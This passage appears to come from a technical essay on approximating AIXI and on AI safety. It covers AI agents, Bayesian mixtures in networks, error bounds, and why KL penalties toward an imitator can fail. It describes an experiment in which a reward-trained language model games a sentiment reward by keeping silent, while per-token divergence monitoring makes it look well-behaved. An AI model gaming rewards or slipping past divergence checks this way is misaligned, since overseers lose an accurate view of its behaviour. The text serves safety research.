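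The thesis also includes a demonstration with a tile that alters the agent so that everything it perceives brings the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser normally until it was within six steps of this tile, then went straight to the tile. Good behavior from a short-sighted approximation is therefore poor evidence of how the same agent would behave with a longer horizon.

### AIQI without its proof's conditions

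Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI, their model-free agent, that uses context trees to predict returns. On three of the tasks from the MC-AIXI-CTW experiments, with eight runs each, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time. It doesn't search through possible futures, so each decision takes little computation. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) reports that AIQI was five to ten times faster than MC-AIXI-CTW in a separate implementation.

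This comparison shows that AIQI needs little experience and computing, but it is weaker evidence about which agent eventually acts better. MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000 steps, a 500th of the number it had needed to play Kuhn poker near-optimally. On a small grid task, it sampled 40 futures per action instead of the 500 used originally. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computing.

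The test also isn't guaranteed to meet the theorem's grain of truth condition, because trees with limited memory may be unable to represent the returns under AIQI's own changing policy. Kim and Lee's proof uses a delay between predictions, which they left out of the test.

### When a trained network becomes a Bayesian mixture

In principle, a network trained only to predict can learn to make the same predictions as the mixture $\xi$. If each training sequence comes from a candidate environment $\nu$ drawn with probability $w(\nu)$, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is exactly $\xi$, including how it updates the probabilities of the environments as a sequence unfolds. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, and it learns about each new sequence from the part it has already processed, which is called in-context learning.

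For example, half the training sequences might come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After one head, the probability of another is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. A tester can compare the network's output with this number. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier studies in which networks trained on suitable data carried out Bayesian inference.

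Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's predictor by training them on the output of random programs. They concluded that such data can teach a network universal prediction strategies. The programs had limited lengths and running times, so even a perfectly trained network would match only a mixture over this restricted class of programs.

Testing a language model trained on human text is harder because nobody can write down its candidates and their weights, but one can still check whether its forecasts are consistent. In the coin example, the forecast for the second toss before seeing the first is 0.5, which must equal the average of the two possible forecasts after seeing it, 0.68 and 0.32. Any Bayesian mixture passes this check, even one with the wrong candidates, so a predictor that fails is not a Bayesian mixture.

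### How a small training error can hide a large one

No real network reaches the minimum loss exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what happens to the bound on prediction error when a network falls slightly short. Let $\eta$ be its excess loss over $\xi$, in bits, added up over a whole sequence. Li and Teng measure errors by the squared differences between true and predicted probabilities. In an environment of prior weight $w$, the ideal mixture's total error is at most $\ln(1/w)$, while the network's is at most about

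$$1.1\Big(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\Big).$$

If $w=2^{-20}$ and $\eta=0.01$, the limit rises from about 14 to about 11,500. Li and Teng also proved that the second term is unavoidable up to a constant factor. If a sequence's opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture, a network could give each symbol a probability of one half for 10,000 steps after that opening, predict perfectly everywhere else, and add at most 0.01 bits to its expected loss. In the environment that always produces this sequence, however, the network would make 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

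The extra error in this example is at most 0.007 when averaged over environments drawn from the training prior, so a benchmark that samples tasks in the same proportions as training would hardly show it. This matters for safety because a deployed system faces one particular environment, which may have been rare in training.

Li and Teng's results support training more on rare but important tasks. For a family of tasks that makes up $2^{-20}$ of training, the bound on average excess error relative to the best predictor for that family is about 7,900. Raising the family's share to 1% lowers the bound to about 9, if the network still achieves the same $\eta$.

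This analysis falls short of the asymptotic theorems in two ways. A network trained on finite data may give zero probability to something absent from that data, in which case its expected loss can be infinite. Li and Teng also assume that test sequences are no longer than training sequences, whereas the asymptotic theorems concern histories of unlimited length.

### Are language models the best approximation of AIXI?

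A representative of AIXI Labs called language models the best known approximation of AIXI in a discussion of the organization's launch. This claim is strongest for prediction, since training on varied sequences pushes a network towards a mixture. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that large networks favor simple explanations. But a general preference for simplicity doesn't ensure that every computable hypothesis keeps a weight close to the one in AIXI's prior, and some safety proofs depend on very small weights.

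AIXI also needs a planner. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains a model that planning could use. To extract it, a tester offers the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a valve open at most $k$ times in 100 attempts or making it open more than $k$ times. If the valve opens 70% of the time, a competent agent changes its choice when $k$ is near 70. The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment and can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent's model is accurate about traps. It also doesn't establish whether the agent plans with the model.

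The critic who argued that reward is meant to carry a message thinks AIXI and advanced AI solve different problems. The critic asked for a series of agents, each better than the last at working out what people want, that ends with one that ignores the message as AIXI would. Ideally, the series would start with today's short training episodes. Such a series would be much better evidence of convergence than similarities between predictors. A commenter described a more direct hybrid, which AIXI Labs calls MC-AIXI-LLM, in which a language model would propose actions and write programs to score the outcomes. Theorems about planners would apply more naturally to this hybrid than to a language model alone.

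### Why a penalty for straying from an imitator can fail

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing it for departing from a base model that only predicts text. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether this penalty keeps an agent's behavior close to that of the people the base model imitates.

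The divergence depends on direction. Suppose the people never take action X, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it isn't sure. The imitator is still an excellent model of the people. If an agent takes X every time that choice comes up, its divergence from the imitator is only $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, per choice, while its divergence from the people is infinite.

Reward training pushes a model toward such actions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an odd reply has probability 1 in 1,000 and reward 1, all other replies have reward 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of the odd reply grow by a factor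 of $e^{10}$ and its probability rises to about 96%.

For an ideal Bayesian imitator, Cohen and colleagues proved that the total cost of switching to reward-seeking can be small. Suppose a simple event $E$ has just happened for the first time. For any value $v$ below the best attainable, some policy $\pi$ has a higher value than $v$ and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\quad\text{bits.}$$

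The first two terms are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the reward function $U$ and recognise $E$. The third is the length of a program for a number that helps to find $\pi$, and $d$ is a constant.

The proof pairs every candidate model of the people with a second one that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The second model is longer by the number of bits on the right-hand side. Past data fit both models equally well, so the second keeps its share of the weight. If the bound is 40 bits, the agent can follow $\pi$ for a million steps with a total penalty of 28 nats. The Golden Handcuffs proof uses almost the same construction, but its extra hypotheses make the agent cautious by predicting disaster, while the ones here make reward-seeking look like something a person might do.

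More training data hardly helps, because the agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before. The complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) instead would be worse. It would fail even with a perfect copy of the people, because only reward-maximising actions would become more likely.

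### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher, and another copy of Mixtral played the student. A separate network rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. The agent had a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation instead of a penalty.

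With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The agent used most of its nats on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent used few nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it had too few to change the spacing, and it switched to empty replies with only moderate success.

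With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can permanently adopt a pattern that the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that so many real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from real teachers' than from the imitator's. When GPT-3.5-turbo was used to compare conversations, it picked the untrained model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85%.

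With the same total budget, longer conversations had empty replies about as often as shorter ones at 10 nats and more often at 20. The divergence per token fell, so a developer monitoring only that figure would have thought the agent was staying closer to the base model. Limiting the total divergence over the conversation is better than limiting the divergence per token.

The experiment supports part of the theorem by showing that an agent can use a small budget to redirect an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't show that the best plans for earning reward are generally simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The experiment included only seven training runs on one task, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than in the others. They considered the systems of the time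 too weak to show the full failure.

The proposed alternative uses the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the agent diverges from the demonstrator no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. If even one plausible model gives an action zero probability, an agent with a finite divergence budget can't take that action.

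This protection has drawbacks. If no complete policy fits within the budget, the agent has to stop and ask for help. The limit may also prevent some of the most useful superhuman behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same possibility.

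### Testing a guarantee carried over to a network

AIXI Labs expects that conclusions from its theory will hold for more capable systems if they pass experimental tests on language-model agents. That expectation needs tests aimed at the step where the proof could fail. For the Golden Handcuffs design, a test could go as follows:

1. Name the assumption. The proof needs the agent to give enough weight to the hypothesis that disaster follows whenever a simple event happens for the first time.
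2. Find a measurable consequence. The agent's predicted value should fall before it takes an action that would complete such an event, and control should pass to a mentor. Testers can use harmless events, such as sending a message to an address that no mentor has used, and offer a reward for them so that the agent has a reason to act.
3. Vary the scale. Testers can change the size of the network, the amount of reward training, the complexity of the event and the size $L$ of the imagined loss. According to the theorem, a larger $L$ should protect against more complex events. If changing $L$ makes no difference, the agent's caution has some other cause, and the proof is no reason to expect it to last.
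4. State in advance what would count as failure. Here, one event that the agent's own planning triggers before any mentor has done so is enough, if the theorem should cover an event of that complexity.

Testers should also run a version of the agent without the imagined loss. If that agent never triggers the events either, the test is too easy to show whether the safeguard works. The MONA experiments used a similar comparison, changing how far ahead training optimized while keeping the rewards the same.

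If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1% for events like those they tried. An agent with a failure rate just under 0.1% could still fail about 1,000 times in a million such events.
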